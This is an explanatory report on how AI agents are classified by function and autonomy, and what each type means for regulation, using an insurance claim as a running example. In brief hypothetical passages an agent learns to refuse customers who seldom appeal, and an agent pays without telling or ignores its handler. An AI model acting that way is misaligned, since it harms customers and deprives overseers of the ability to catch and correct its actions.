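# Types of AI agents by autonomy and function, and the regulatory problems each type raises

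## What is an AI agent, and what are the four types?

An AI agent is software, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment, such as a company's database, a web browser or a road, to pursue a goal. A chatbot can explain what a car insurance policy covers, while an agent can also open the claim file, ask the garage for a missing invoice and pay the claim. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) dates the term's use in computer science to the 1970s. The term also covers self-driving cars and chess engines. Newer agents run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. This makes the agents general-purpose, so the same model can check invoices and write code.

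Some AI agents do one narrow job, while others run a whole process, make decisions and carry them out, or act in groups. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) warn in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that holding very different agents to identical standards will either create needless barriers for some or leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others.

### How an agent works

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components of an agent: a model, tools and instructions. Many agents also have some form of memory. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

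A language model on its own only turns text into text, so it cannot open a file or move money. Other software does that for it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides this software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs the model in a loop and translates between its text and real actions. The scaffold supplies the tools and memory.

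Suppose a driver backs her car into a bollard. A garage repairs it and sends the insurer an invoice for €1,800, and the insurer uses an agent to check the invoice.

1. The harness gives the model its instructions (check that the invoice matches the damage), the driver's report, and a list of tools. One tool opens documents and another adds a note to the claim file.
2. The model produces a short piece of text that amounts to a request: open the invoice.
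3. The harness carries out the request and adds the invoice to the text that the model receives next.
4. The invoice includes a headlamp, which the driver never mentioned. The model now requests the photographs.
5. The photographs show a cracked headlamp. The model writes a note that the invoice matches the damage, and the harness ends the run.

Reid and colleagues call the three moves plan, act and observe, and the agent repeats them until it finishes. No programmer wrote a rule to fetch the photographs if a headlamp turns up. The model chose that step based on the result of the previous one. Choosing steps this way makes agents useful for messy work, but it also means a developer cannot list in advance everything an agent will do.

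The loop needs a way to stop. OpenAI lists a finished output, an error and a maximum number of turns as common exit conditions. Without a turn limit, the agent could keep requesting missing photographs indefinitely. During a single run, the agent's memory is mostly the growing record of earlier steps. A scaffold can also keep notes from one claim to the next.

An agent's tools determine what it can do. OpenAI sorts them into data tools, which fetch information, action tools, which change something, and orchestration tools, which are other agents that the first agent can call on. If the insurer in the example replaced the note-writing tool with one that makes bank transfers, it would have a very different agent built on the same model. An agent's capability (what it is able to do) is therefore distinct from its autonomy (how far its designers let it run without its user's involvement). The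 model that checks the invoice may be capable of settling the claim, but the insurer decides whether it may do so alone.

### Why the definition is in dispute

There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that Singapore acknowledges this in its governance framework for agents and describes some common features instead. Agents plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that the user sets.

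Lassiter and Bent put two leading AI companies' definitions of an agent side by side. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition focuses on the result and whom it is for, while Anthropic's focuses on how the system works internally, particularly whether the model picks the next step.

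The difference matters when someone has to decide which systems a rule covers. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026), for example, describes how the German insurer handles simple pet insurance claims. The customer uploads an invoice. Software extracts the text, AI models validate fields such as the date and policy number and compare them with the policy data, and uncertain cases go to staff. In 2025 the company fully automated 49.7% of its pet claims in Germany, and customers with simple claims received their money within hours.

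Whether that system counts as an agent depends on the definition. Its sequence appears to be fixed in advance. If so, Anthropic would class it as a "workflow", its term for systems in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while OpenAI's one-sentence definition would include it as an agent. A rule that borrows Anthropic's wording will therefore miss a system that pays out money without anyone approving the payment. But OpenAI's definition, read literally, also covers a bank's standing order, which nobody wants to regulate as AI.

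OpenAI's guide narrows the company's definition by excluding simple chatbots, classifiers and any application in which the language model does not control the workflow, so the pet-claims system probably falls outside the definition again. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a tutorial for programmers, defines an agent differently, as an AI system that has instructions, guardrails and access to tools, and takes action for the user.

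Public bodies disagree just as much. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) counts a service as an agent if it can take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. This definition includes even recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show. Reid and colleagues don't count a system as an agent unless it has the loop.

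The related term "agentic AI" is also disputed. The DRCF uses it for systems of several agents, as does *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Osmond and Jego (2026), who surveyed eleven official and academic frameworks in *Mind the Gap*, object to the EU's data protection supervisor using it this way. They argue that a single model with tools and a goal already acts on the world, so a rule limited to groups of agents would miss it. They are right about this, since one agent with a payment tool can empty an account on its own. They also find that loose definitions make rules both too broad and too narrow: the rules cover systems that pose no special risk and miss the engineering choices that do create risk, such as which tools an agent may call.

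The vagueness also causes problems outside rule-making. Lassiter and Bent note that researchers test quite different systems under one name, and that users misjudge when they need to take over from the software.

A good argument for the narrower, loop-based definition is that a system that chooses its own steps is harder to test than one that follows a fixed sequence. The argument for the broad definition at the start of this section is that a driver whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim is just as badly off whether the system chose its steps or a programmer fixed them.

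### Four types in one insurance claim

Insurance claims suit agents well because they arrive as letters, photographs and bills. OpenAI gives a home insurance claim as an example of work worth handing to an agent. The claim for the bumper and headlamp can illustrate all four types.

A *task-specific agent* does one bounded job and hands its output to a person or another program. The invoice checker above, for example, reads the bill, compares it with the photographs and leaves a note for a claims handler. If it misreads €1,800 as €18,000, the error stays in the file until somebody acts on it.

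A *workflow agent* sequences and routes many steps, tools or other agents to complete a process. In the claim it asks the driver for a missing form, reminds the garage about the invoice, passes the invoice to the checker and then sends the file either to the queue for simple cases or to the fraud team. It does not decide the claim, though a driver whose file lands with the fraud team may wait weeks longer for her money. (The name is awkward next to Anthropic's vocabulary, where a "workflow" is precisely the fixed sequence that is not an agent. A workflow agent runs the process and chooses the route.)

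A *decision-execution agent* makes a choice and puts it into effect. An insurer's agent, for example, approves a claim and pays it, or refuses it and sends the letter. Other agents of this kind might trade shares or delete records. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers, explained to American insurance regulators how such software differs from software that assists a person. According to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), Imsirovic described software that prepares a claim summary for a human adjuster as assistive, even where the outcome matters a good deal to the customer. Imsirovic put software that routes and pays claims in a much more demanding category because it combines high impact with delegated action.

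A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, whether they have one owner or many. Here the garage's agent asks for €1,800, the insurer's agent offers €1,500, and the driver's agent insists on a hire car while the repair continues. Each offer depends on the replies to the last one. Reid and colleagues treat this dependence as the defining feature. Agents can interact through messages or just through a file that they all read and write, and the group can behave in ways that can't be fully predicted from any single agent's design.

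That kind of three-way negotiation mostly doesn't happen yet. Reid and colleagues consulted companies, including insurers, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. When a customer-facing system contained several agents, one usually handed the case to the next, and often only one was active at a time. They also found that consumers' own agents were starting to appear as "users" of companies' services, which is how the driver's side of the negotiation would begin.

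"Task-specific", "workflow" and "decision-execution" describe what an agent does, while "multi-agent" describes how several agents are arranged, so one product can belong to several types. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025) describes one example, Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025. It handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. A planner agent starts the process. Separate agents then check the coverage, the weather on the day and any signs of fraud, and another calculates the payout. A cyber agent monitors data security, and an audit agent writes up the result for an employee, who makes the payment decision. The process takes less than five minutes up to the employee's review.

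The weather checker is a task-specific agent, the planner is a workflow agent, and the seven agents together form a multi-agent system with one owner. Nemo is not a decision-execution agent as long as the employee makes the decisions. If the employee were removed and the planner had a payment tool, Nemo would become one, even if the weather checker stayed the same.

These four types are a working classification with no single canonical source. Earlier researchers sorted agents mainly by their internal design. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) sorted 102 products sold to consumers as agents by their advertised use; one group, for example, was for research and recommendations. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* classifies agents by role, autonomy, predictability and context. The four types used here are useful because they follow a claim from paperwork to payment and show where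 a person could still catch a mistake.

### Who the agent acts for, and where the person stands

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The idea comes from law and economics, where, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain, it describes a lawyer's client or the shareholders whom a company's directors serve. In the negotiation over the headlamp, the principals are the insurer, the garage and the driver. The principal is easy to misidentify. A friendly agent on the insurer's website may help the driver fill in her form, but its principal is the insurer.

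The *developer* builds the model or the agent, and the *deployer* uses it under its own authority. An insurer that buys a finished claims agent from a software company is a deployer. But the roles can overlap. Osmond and Jego give the example of a deployer that takes a freely downloadable model, wraps it in a loop and gives it access to a live database. The model's developer made something that produces text, and the deployer turned it into an agent.

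A last set of terms describes where people stand while the agent runs. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used them to sort robotic weapons, and they carry over to payments without much strain:

- With a human *in* the loop, a claims handler approves each payment before it leaves.
- With a human *on* the loop, payments leave by themselves while a handler watches and can stop them.
- With a human *out of* the loop, nobody takes part while the agent runs.

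The boundaries between having a human in, on and out of the loop are not sharp. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop. A handler supervising an agent that makes a thousand payments an hour is in much the same position.

Companies also use the terms loosely. Allianz describes its oversight as "human-in-the-loop" but then explains that designated people monitor the AI and can intervene, which is a human on the loop. Its two accounts of Nemo also differ in emphasis. In 2025 Allianz wrote that payout decisions are never automated, while in 2026 it stressed that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. An insurer could require a person to approve every refusal but let small payments go through automatically. The same agent would then have a human in the loop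 for refusals and on the loop, or out of it, for small payments.

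## How did earlier researchers classify agents?

The four types above are based on what agents do with a claim and how many of them interact. Researchers in the 1990s mostly classified agents by how they work internally. A textbook and three papers from 1995 and 1996 do this in different ways, and each way gives a supervisor something different to inspect.

### How the agent chooses its next action

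The textbook is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Colleges and universities adopted it quickly, and 200 were using it in 1995, according to Franklin and Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996). Russell and Norvig sort agents into five classes by their decision mechanism, meaning whatever turns incoming information into an action. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) restates these classes. An agent of each class would handle the driver's claim for her bumper and headlamp differently.

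A *simple reflex agent* matches what it currently perceives against a table of if-then rules. A thermostat is the usual example. For the claim, the rule might be to pay if the policy is valid and the invoice is under €2,000. A supervisor can read the whole table and work out in advance what the agent will do with any invoice. But the agent has no memory, so if the garage sends its €1,800 invoice twice, the agent pays it twice.

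A *model-based agent* keeps a record of the parts of the world that it can't currently perceive, and updates the record as it receives new information. If a garage sends an insurer the same invoice twice, the record shows that the insurer has already paid it, so the agent doesn't pay again. The agent's supervisor has to check the record as well as the rules, because the record can be wrong. If the bank returned the first payment and nobody told the agent, the agent will still treat the invoice as paid.

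A *goal-based agent* is given a description of the situation it should bring about and searches for a series of steps that leads there. Suppose the insurer writes the goal as "claim closed". The agent can reach it by fetching the photographs, checking the bill and paying, but also by refusing the claim, because a goal doesn't rank the outcomes that satisfy it. A supervisor who reads the goal can catch this mistake before the agent handles any claims.

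A *utility-based agent* has a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score, and it picks the action with the best expected score. Suppose the agent can either pay the €1,800 now or send an assessor, who costs €150, takes ten days and on average gets the bill down to €1,500. If the insurer counts each day of the driver's waiting as a cost of *w* euros, then:

- paying now costs 1,800
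- sending the assessor costs 1,500 + 150 + 10*w*

The agent sends the assessor whenever *w* is below €15. A supervisor who finds *w* set at €5 knows why drivers are waiting and which number to change.

A *learning agent* changes its own behaviour in response to feedback. A developer can add learning to any of the other four kinds of agent, so it is more an addition than a separate kind. The supervisor can read the agent's current rules or weights, but they may be different next month, so the supervisor also needs to inspect the feedback. If an insurer scores its agent by how few customers appeal against a refusal, the agent may learn to refuse the customers who seldom appeal, and the supervisor won't find that rule in the original design.

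Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Intelligent agents* (1995), divided agents more coarsely, by whether an agent contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and reasons with it.

A *deliberative* agent has a central model of its world and uses symbolic reasoning to decide what to do. One example is HOMER, a simulated robot submarine from 1990. HOMER took instructions in a subset of English of about 800 words, planned how to collect and move objects around a two-dimensional "Seaworld", changed its plans when necessary, and answered questions about what it had done. A *reactive* agent has no such model and does no complex symbolic reasoning. Rodney Brooks of MIT built reactive robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, that compete for control of the machine.

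Researchers developed reactive agents out of frustration with deliberative ones, which had to translate the real world into accurate symbols and then reason with them. Both steps took time. In the mid-1980s, David Chapman's theoretical results suggested that even refined planning programs would be unusable wherever time was short. But Wooldridge and Jennings noted that developers had to handcraft each reactive agent, which could take a long period of experiment.

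*Hybrid* agents combine the two designs. TouringMachines, which Innes Ferguson developed for a 1992 doctoral thesis, had one layer that reacted to events too fast for planning, another that made plans, and a third that modelled other agents. Control rules settled conflicts between the layers' proposed actions.

The division matters to a supervisor because it affects where the agent's goal is written down. Somebody can look up the goal of a deliberative agent, but a reactive agent's goal is implicit in its wiring. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling found a middle way, in which the designer describes the agent in logic and a program compiles the description into a simple digital circuit. An inspector who opened the circuit would find no symbols or stated goal, but could still ask for the original description. Wooldridge and Jennings were more worried about hybrid agents. They thought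 such designs tended to be ad hoc, and they reported an argument that without a good theoretical model of an agent "we shall never really understand why it works".

### What kind of thing the agent is

Neither classification covers interaction between agents in much detail. Nwana, in *Software agents* (1996), made cooperation one of three basic properties of agents, together with autonomy and learning. Müller, in *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents* (1998), later added "interacting agents" as a research thread alongside the reactive and deliberative ones.

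Nwana, who worked at the research laboratories of the telecoms company BT, drew the three properties as overlapping circles and named the overlaps:

- *Collaborative agents* combine autonomy and cooperation.
- *Interface agents* combine autonomy and learning.
- *Collaborative learning agents* combine cooperation and learning.
- *Smart agents* have all three.

Nwana knew of no existing collaborative learning agents and dropped them from the final list. Smart agents didn't exist either, but Nwana kept them on the list as a goal.

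The main example of collaborative agents is a system at Carnegie Mellon University that arranged visits. Some agents looked up the visitor's interests and employer. Another picked suitable faculty members and got their availability from their calendar agents. The system then drew up a timetable, booked the rooms and checked with a human organiser. In the insurance claim, the agents of the garage, the insurer and the driver would be collaborative if they negotiated the bill.

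An interface agent works more like a personal assistant that watches its user work. *A Panoramic Overview of the Different Agent Types*, the part of Nwana's survey that describes each type, lists four ways it can learn: by imitating the user, from the user's approval or disapproval, from explicit instructions, and by asking other agents. If an insurer gave one to each claims handler, the agent would learn the handler's shortcuts, including any bad ones, so a supervisor would have to check the handler's habits as well as the software.

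Nwana then added mobile agents (which move between computers), information agents (which search the internet), reactive agents and hybrid agents, for a total of seven types. Two reviewers objected before the paper came out. One complained that the list mixed agents defined by their function with agents defined by their underlying technology, and wanted two separate dimensions. Nwana mostly disagreed but admitted to trading accuracy for clarity. The reviewer's objection seems right, because an information agent can also be mobile, so two inspectors could correctly classify the same program under different types.

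Franklin and Graesser address a more basic problem, that a definition of an agent can also fit ordinary computer programs. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. Franklin and Graesser point out that this covers every program if input counts as perceiving and output counts as acting. They propose a stricter test, under which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later.

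A payroll program fails the test because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, although one that corrects text as the user types might pass. A thermostat passes, a result Franklin and Graesser accept in order to have a definition at all.

The test distinguishes agents from ordinary programs fairly well, but it doesn't show which software is risky. An insurer's overnight payment run reads a list of approved claims, transfers the money and stops. Like the payroll program, it is not an agent under the test, but an error in it could empty the insurer's account.

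Franklin and Graesser sketch a family tree, like the ones biologists use, of everything that meets their definition of an agent. Its top level divides agents into biological, robotic and computational types. Computational agents divide into software agents and artificial life, and software agents into task-specific agents, entertainment agents and computer viruses. Below that level, they suggest sorting agents by features, such as whether they plan, learn or move between machines.

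Franklin and Graesser's example of a task-specific agent is Sumpy, a program that maintains the files on a computer. Sumpy consists of four smaller agents: one moves through the file system, one compresses files, one makes backups, and one puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Each senses and acts for itself, so Sumpy is both a single agent and a multi-agent system. Franklin and Graesser use "task-specific" more loosely than this report does, since Sumpy compresses the files itself and doesn't hand its output to anyone. They also distinguish systems like Sumpy from "societies" of agents, such as scheduling agents that meet to arrange an appointment for their users and then disperse.

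### Do the old classes fit today's agents?

These categories fit parts of today's agents, but rarely a whole agent. Suppose the invoice checker from the opening section, which runs on a language model, is instructed to refer every bill above €2,000 to a person. When it follows that instruction, it behaves like a simple reflex agent. Its growing record of earlier steps serves as a model of the claim. It also has a goal, to check the invoice against the damage, and chooses its own steps towards it. If the insurer asks it to weigh a quick payment against an assessor's visit, it compares the outcomes. If the scaffold keeps notes from one claim to the next, its later decisions change with experience.

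So a single language model can behave like all five of Russell and Norvig's classes of agent, and the insurer can add or remove most of these behaviors by editing a paragraph of instructions. A rule that applied only to utility-based agents, for example, would start or stop applying whenever an edit added or removed that behavior.

Lassiter and Bent still list deliberative, reactive and hybrid agents as three common architectures. A language model is hard to place among them. It plans in sentences, which looks deliberative, but nobody gave it an explicit symbolic model of the world or rules of logic to reason with. The finished product is probably closest to a hybrid, particularly if the harness blocks every payment above a limit, whatever the model requests. That limit is ordinary code, which a supervisor can read as easily as a rule in a thermostat.

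According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), earlier agents depended on hard-coded rules or narrowly defined reward functions, whereas developers now use a pretrained language model as a general-purpose controller. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting agents as less deterministic and less predictable, and in that respect more like humans than computers.

In the claim example, this means a supervisor can't look up *w*. The language model may well act as if each day the driver waits were worth a certain amount of money, but no line of code contains that figure. A supervisor could try to estimate it by giving the agent invented claims with different delays and amounts, and noting where it switches from paying to sending the assessor. The estimate would hold for those claims and that wording of the instructions, and somebody would have to measure it again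 after the next model update.

Wooldridge and Jennings note that people attribute beliefs and goals to a complicated system when they can't usefully explain its mechanism. They cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one could coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current when it believes we want it to. That description is useless because everyone understands how a light switch works. This kind of description is often the best one available for a language model, but it only summarises behaviour. A supervisor who writes "the agent's goal is to settle claims fairly" has described how the agent behaves without finding that goal in its mechanism.

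One reasonable objection is that agents built on language models have files that record their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in plain language, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out. The paper's example is the agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The software feeds each agent's important memories of the day to the language model, which then writes a plan for the next day. Anyone who can read English can read those files, unlike the logical formulas inside many agents of the 1990s.

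Supervisors should ask for such files, but the files are text that the model receives and produces, and the model still makes the choice at each step. Even if a file reads "treat every driver fairly", a supervisor can only find out what the agent will do about a headlamp that might have been cracked before the accident by testing the agent on such cases.

### What a regulator also needs to know

Even a regulator who fully understood an agent's internal design would lack much of the information they need. For example, if the insurer replaced the invoice checker's note-writing tool with the payment tool mentioned earlier, the same model would pay every bill it accepted.

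| Classification | Sorts agents by | With the note-writing tool | With the payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | How the agent picks an action | Mostly goal-based | Mostly goal-based |
| Wooldridge and Jennings | Whether it reasons with a symbolic model | Hybrid, arguably | Hybrid, arguably |
| Nwana | Mainly autonomy, cooperation and learning | Not an agent, if it neither learns nor cooperates | Not an agent, if it neither learns nor cooperates |
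| Franklin and Graesser | What kind of thing it is, then its features | Task-specific software agent | Task-specific software agent |
| The four types used here | What it does with its output, and how many agents interact | Task-specific | Decision-execution |

None of the older classifications reflects the change that matters most to the driver and to the insurer's finances. They also don't reflect permissions, since two insurers can run identical software with different rules on who must approve a payment. Nor does an agent's design show whom it works for. An agent with the same architecture could negotiate for the insurer on Monday and for the driver, against the insurer, on Tuesday.

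This is hardly a fault in the older work, which was meant to help people build agents. Franklin and Graesser quote Russell and Norvig's warning that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". Lawmakers need a stricter definition, because a company has to know whether a rule covers its software.

Some of them anticipated the other questions. Franklin and Graesser mention that one could classify agents by the range and effectiveness of their actions, which is close to what a regulator would want, but they don't pursue the idea. Nwana imagined coming home from work as the owner of a used car that a software agent had negotiated for and bought. Nwana also asked whether the company that wrote an agent, the user who customised it, or both would be responsible if it gave bad advice and other people lost money. Nwana expected new legislation to be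 necessary but thought the matter was not critical yet, and the seven types don't take it into account.

Internal design still matters to a regulator because it determines how anyone can check the agent. A regulator can check a rule table by reading it, but has to check a language model largely by running it. If one insurer pays claims with a rule table and another pays them with a language model, both have decision-execution agents, but the two agents need very different tests. It makes sense to ask first what an agent can do, with whose permission and for whom, and then to use the older classes to decide what evidence to demand.

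Early researchers' complaints about the word "agent" remain their most relevant point. Wooldridge and Jennings worried in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise" term. A year later Nwana sympathised with the cynics who felt that "everybody is now calling everything an agent", and cited an article that counted print monitors and automatic fax redial as simple agents. Vendors were already selling "compression agents" and "system agents", which Nwana said were just disk compressors and operating systems. Nwana predicted that many more companies would put the label on products that didn't qualify. A rule that relied on the label would therefore have covered a disk compressor but missed a program that ran payments overnight without being called an agent.

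## How can an agent's autonomy be measured?

A lawmaker who can't rely on the word "agent" could base a rule on how much a system does without a person. Engineers began measuring this long before anyone sold AI agents, and the best-known scale comes from research on underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate these vehicles remotely, especially their arms and sensors.

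Nobody at the time could build a robot that did this underwater work alone, and an operator on the surface had to cope with murky water and delayed signals, so the question was how to divide the work between them. In one system being developed at MIT, the operator could program an arm to take a nut off a bolt, watch it work, and take back control at any time by pulling on a stick.

### From ten levels to four functions

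Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later restated it in slightly different words. Applied to the driver's €1,800 claim, their version runs roughly like this:

1. The computer offers no help, and the claims handler does everything.
2. The computer lists all the possible responses to the claim.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one, such as paying in full.
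5. It pays if the handler approves.
6. It gives the handler a limited time to object, and then pays.
7. It pays, and always tells the handler afterwards.
8. It pays, and tells the handler only if asked.
9. It pays, and its own program determines whether the handler hears about it.
10. It handles the claim entirely alone and ignores the handler.

At level 5 the handler is in the loop, and at level 6 on the loop. From level 7 upwards the agent pays before the handler can object, and the levels differ mainly in what the handler finds out afterwards. This matters because a handler who never hears about a wrong payment can't try to recover it. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, also lists levels of automation from high to low. It requires an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. A payment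 agent at level 8 or above would struggle to meet that requirement.

The OECD's shorter scale, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, has four levels: the system only recommends, it acts if a person approves, it acts unless a person stops it, or it acts with no human involvement. The last three match the terms in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop, and the first has no equivalent among them.

Software that does only part of a job is hard to place on these scales. The invoice checker, for example, works without anyone's help but doesn't suggest whether to pay. It doesn't clearly fit any of the ten levels, most of which concern choosing a response and carrying it out.

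Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing a job into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different extent:

| Function | In the claim | Invoice checker | Adviser | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Fetching the invoice and photographs | High | High | High |
| Analysing it | Comparing the bill with the damage | High | High | High |
| Selecting a decision | Choosing to pay, refuse or send an assessor | Low | High | High |
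| Implementing the action | Transferring the money | Low | Low | High |

The ratings in the table are illustrative. The adviser and the executor can run on the same model, read the same files and reach the same conclusion. They differ only in the table's last row. A regulator who looked only at the software's sophistication or accuracy would see no difference between them. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, uses *type* for the function being automated and *level* for the division of control between the person and the machine. Taylor attributes many of automation's unexpected problems, including losses of safety, to designers who fix both in advance. An insurer could instead let the software pay for a cracked headlamp but only give advice when somebody is injured.

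An adviser with a low rating for implementation can still do harm, since a busy handler may accept whatever it suggests. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They wanted designers to judge a system first by its effects on people's workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

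The most familiar scale of autonomy is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars, which has six levels, from 0 (the driver does everything) to 5 (the car never needs a driver). Its main addition is the idea that autonomy can depend on conditions. A level 4 car needs no driver, but only in specified circumstances, such as on certain roads or in certain weather. Similarly, an insurer's agent might settle claims below €2,000 alone and pass the rest to a person.

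### Four dimensions instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels to AI agents in general, but they made autonomy only one of four dimensions. The others are efficacy (how far an agent can change its environment, and how much that environment matters), goal complexity and generality. Each runs from 0 to 5. Three of them are simple ladders:

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
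|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal dictates | Has no goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task, with everything else under direct oversight | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a set of closely related tasks |
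| 3 | Does most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical points | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different mental skills |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them difficult | Works across most human mental tasks |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Can also generate its own goals and interpret vague ones | Can do every human mental task |

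Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy (level 5) is undesirable because the principal loses control. They would accept it only for an agent that has limited capabilities, is robustly aligned (roughly, it reliably does what people intend) and has effects that stay wholly contained.

A goal is more complex when it involves more steps, more choices at each step, more criteria to balance and more constraints. Switching off a light is a much simpler goal than choosing an interest rate for a national economy. Similarly, "settle the claim" is simpler than "settle the claim within ten days, without overpaying the garage or losing the customer". As a rough measure of goal complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest comparing the number of steps in a plan with the number a person would need for the same task.

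Judging an agent's efficacy means assessing both how much it can change within its environment and what kind of environment it acts in. A *simulated* environment has controlled boundaries, and its operator can often reset it. In a *mediated* environment, the agent affects the world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a *physical* environment, the agent handles tangible objects without human help, and nobody can simply reset the result.

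| Environment | Only observes | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

An agent that only observes scores 0 everywhere. For the rest, the scores follow a simple rule. Count minor, intermediate and comprehensive impact as 1, 2 and 3, and count the three environments from top to bottom in the same way. Then:

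efficacy = impact + environment − 1

A step up in power therefore counts the same as a step towards the physical world. There is no particular reason for this equal weighting, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who offer the matrix as initial guidance, say the weights may need adjusting for specific uses.

The paper also mentions a more exact measure of impact called *empowerment*, a number between 0 and 1 for how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent will sense later. A score below 0.33 would count as minor impact, and one of 0.67 or more as comprehensive. This makes sense for a robot that moves around a room and sees the result, but it could be badly misleading for an agent that moves money. The insurer's overnight payment run from the previous section never senses what happens after a transfer, so its empowerment would be close to zero even if it emptied the account.

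Payments also fit awkwardly into the matrix. A bank transfer isn't simulated, it isn't mediated because it needs no human intermediary, and it isn't physical in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense because it moves no tangible object. This gap is odd because they introduce efficacy by contrasting a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, and the matrix has no row for the second.

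Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the four scores together into what they call an agentic profile, and they give profiles for four systems:

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses its moves without human oversight, though people start the games and deal with technical problems. It can affect only a simulated board. ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot, affects the world only through the people who read its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also operate a browser and send commands to other software, so it scores higher on efficacy. Waymo's driverless car acts directly on the physical world and can handle most surprises, sometimes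 with remote help, but its only task is driving.

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, so autonomy alone does not distinguish a program confined to a board game from one that can act on the internet. The Waymo car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so there is no sensible way to say which is "more of an agent" overall.

Both language models are long out of date, but the profiles would have needed updating anyway. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a profile describes a particular deployment and changes when a developer adds tools, memory or better reasoning to the same model. They recommend reassessing agents regularly, and they leave open when a modified agent becomes a different one.

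The insurance agents show how this works. The scores below are an illustration and don't come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

| Agent | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checker that writes a note | A.1 | E.2 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Same checker, but it pays accepted invoices under €2,000 | A.4 | E.3 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Workflow agent that chases documents and routes the file | A.3 | E.3 | GC.3 | G.2 |
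| Insurer's negotiating agent, with a handler confirming the final sum | A.3 | E.2 | GC.4 | G.2 |

Giving the checker a payment tool and permission to use it changes its autonomy and efficacy scores but not the other two. The classifications of the 1990s did not capture this change. The generality scores are low because they describe the job the insurer has set up. The underlying language model, which can also write poems and computer code, would score at least G.3.

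Efficacy was the hardest to score. The payment version gets E.3 here because the agent pays without human intervention, which makes the physical row the nearest fit, and because a cap limits each payment. Someone who considered a steady stream of €1,800 payments more than a minor impact would give it E.4. The workflow agent also gets E.3, because although people act on its output, a driver whose file it sends to the fraud team may wait for weeks. Two careful inspectors could easily disagree by a level on any of these scores, which would be a serious problem if a legal duty began at E.4.

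The negotiating agent's profile also leaves out the garage's agent and the driver's agent on the other side. Each of them would have its own profile, but no profile would cover the negotiation between them.

### Measuring autonomy by the user's role

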